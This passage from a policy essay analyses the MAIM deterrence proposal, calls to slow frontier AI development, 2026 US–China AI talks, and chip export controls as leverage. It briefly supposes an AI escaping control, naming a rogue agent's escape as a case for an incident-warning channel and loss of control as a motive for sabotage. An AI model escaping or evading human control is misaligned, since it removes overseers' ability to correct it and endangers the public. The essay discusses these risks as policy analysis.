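*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different way to prevent domination. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state close to gaining decisive power through AI, fearing either that it would succeed or that it would lose control of the AI. They think this threat would deter every state from making an all-out attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine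 of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. To keep this from becoming a wider war, the three want states to make the steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities. They also recommend keeping advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, and making more chips at home.

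Critics doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state under MAIM has to strike before its rival succeeds, based on intelligence about software. Suppose that a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded and 30 from retaliation if it sabotaged the rival, and that sabotage always works. The state would gain by attacking once it thought the rival's chance of success was above 30 per cent, even though there would still be about a 70 per cent chance at that point that the attack was unnecessary.

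If sabotage worked only half the time, the state should wait until the chance of success reached 60 per cent, and by then it might be too late. Sabotage could easily fail, because developers can spread their work over many sites, keep copies of a model and repair damaged equipment. Spies might also miss an algorithmic breakthrough if it didn't need an unusual data centre. The threat is therefore weakest against a well-hidden project, and a government that feared sabotage would hide its project well.

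MAIM is hard to reconcile with the entente. The closer an alliance gets to a decisive advantage, the more reason China has to attack. If the threat of sabotage worked as a deterrent, neither side could use a large lead to dominate the other, so the lead would be worth less. An alliance that wanted stability might have to show China that it was not trying to win outright.

### Calls to slow the frontier

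According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They were concerned about AI systems that speed up work on the next generation of AI.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow down so safety work could keep up. He proposed three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination including China. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, and that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

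In the same essay, Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The two requests conflict, because slowing down uses up the lead. If China keeps going at full speed while the leader slows to a fraction f of its former speed, a lead of L months lasts:

L ÷ (1 − f) months

If American laboratories slowed to half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, and a two-year lead would last four years. Tighter controls could therefore allow a longer slowdown by widening the lead. Chinese laboratories would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models through distillation, and the lead would then last longer than these figures.

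The proposed alliance does not oblige its members to use their lead to improve safety. Kumari reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. Amodei called for restraint and tighter controls together, which made it easy for Beijing to dismiss both.

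### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have nevertheless started talking. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

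On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims are modest but useful. For example, a warning that a rogue AI agent had escaped could stop one country from mistaking the agent's actions for a cyberattack by the other.

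Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. Xi called for closer coordination on safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but gave no terms. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a weaker outcome, with promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

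The summit went ahead even though China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule that week, which suggests that the two countries can compete and talk at the same time. It doesn't yet show that they can agree to major concessions, since neither has promised to delay a model, admit an inspector or give up any computing power. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

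### When would chips help an agreement?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. This gives some reason to think that an alliance could withhold chips from a rival and still negotiate with it over AI. But an AI agreement could be harder to reach, because it might have to cover the same chips that the alliance was withholding, whereas the missile limits did not require the Soviet Union to accept the technology controls.

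| | Chips help an agreement if | Chips prevent an agreement if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The limits also bind American companies | The aim is to keep China permanently behind |
| Reward | China wants the chips and trusts the offer | China prefers its own chips or expects another cutoff |
| Flexibility | Washington can relax the controls in return for concessions | Congress has fixed the controls by law |
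| Timing | China still depends on foreign chips and machines | China can make enough of its own |
| Allies | The main suppliers agree on what to offer | One supplier sells anyway or refuses to relax its controls |

Washington has not made good use of this leverage so far. It approved large sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies without asking China for any commitment on AI safety. Since Beijing was discouraging those purchases, the approval may have been worth less to the Chinese government than to the companies. The AI Overwatch Act, if it passes, would temporarily stop a president from approving sales of the best chips without getting anything in return, but also from trading that approval for something valuable.

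China has leverage in rare earths, and neither Beijing nor Washington treats AI separately from other issues. Daniel Remler, a former US official who took part in an earlier AI dialogue with China, told NDTV that leaders had to weigh AI against everything else, from the war in Iran to minerals. A dispute over yttrium, a rare earth, could therefore interrupt talks about dangerous AI models.

Chips could also help enforce an agreement that both the United States and China wanted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chokepoints in chip production to prevent any country from training models with more than an agreed amount of compute. A registry would track the chips, governments would license or limit production, and built-in controls would block runs above the cap. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware isn't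 ready and the political will may be missing. The plan uses many of the same tools as the alliance but applies them to American companies too, which would give China a much better reason to accept it.

Any such system would need an honest count of China's chips, and existing controls make that harder to get. Declaring smuggled chips would expose the smugglers to prosecution and the chips' owners to sanctions, so China would have a strong reason to hide them from inspectors. The United States might have to offer amnesty for chips already in China while still punishing anyone who smuggled more.
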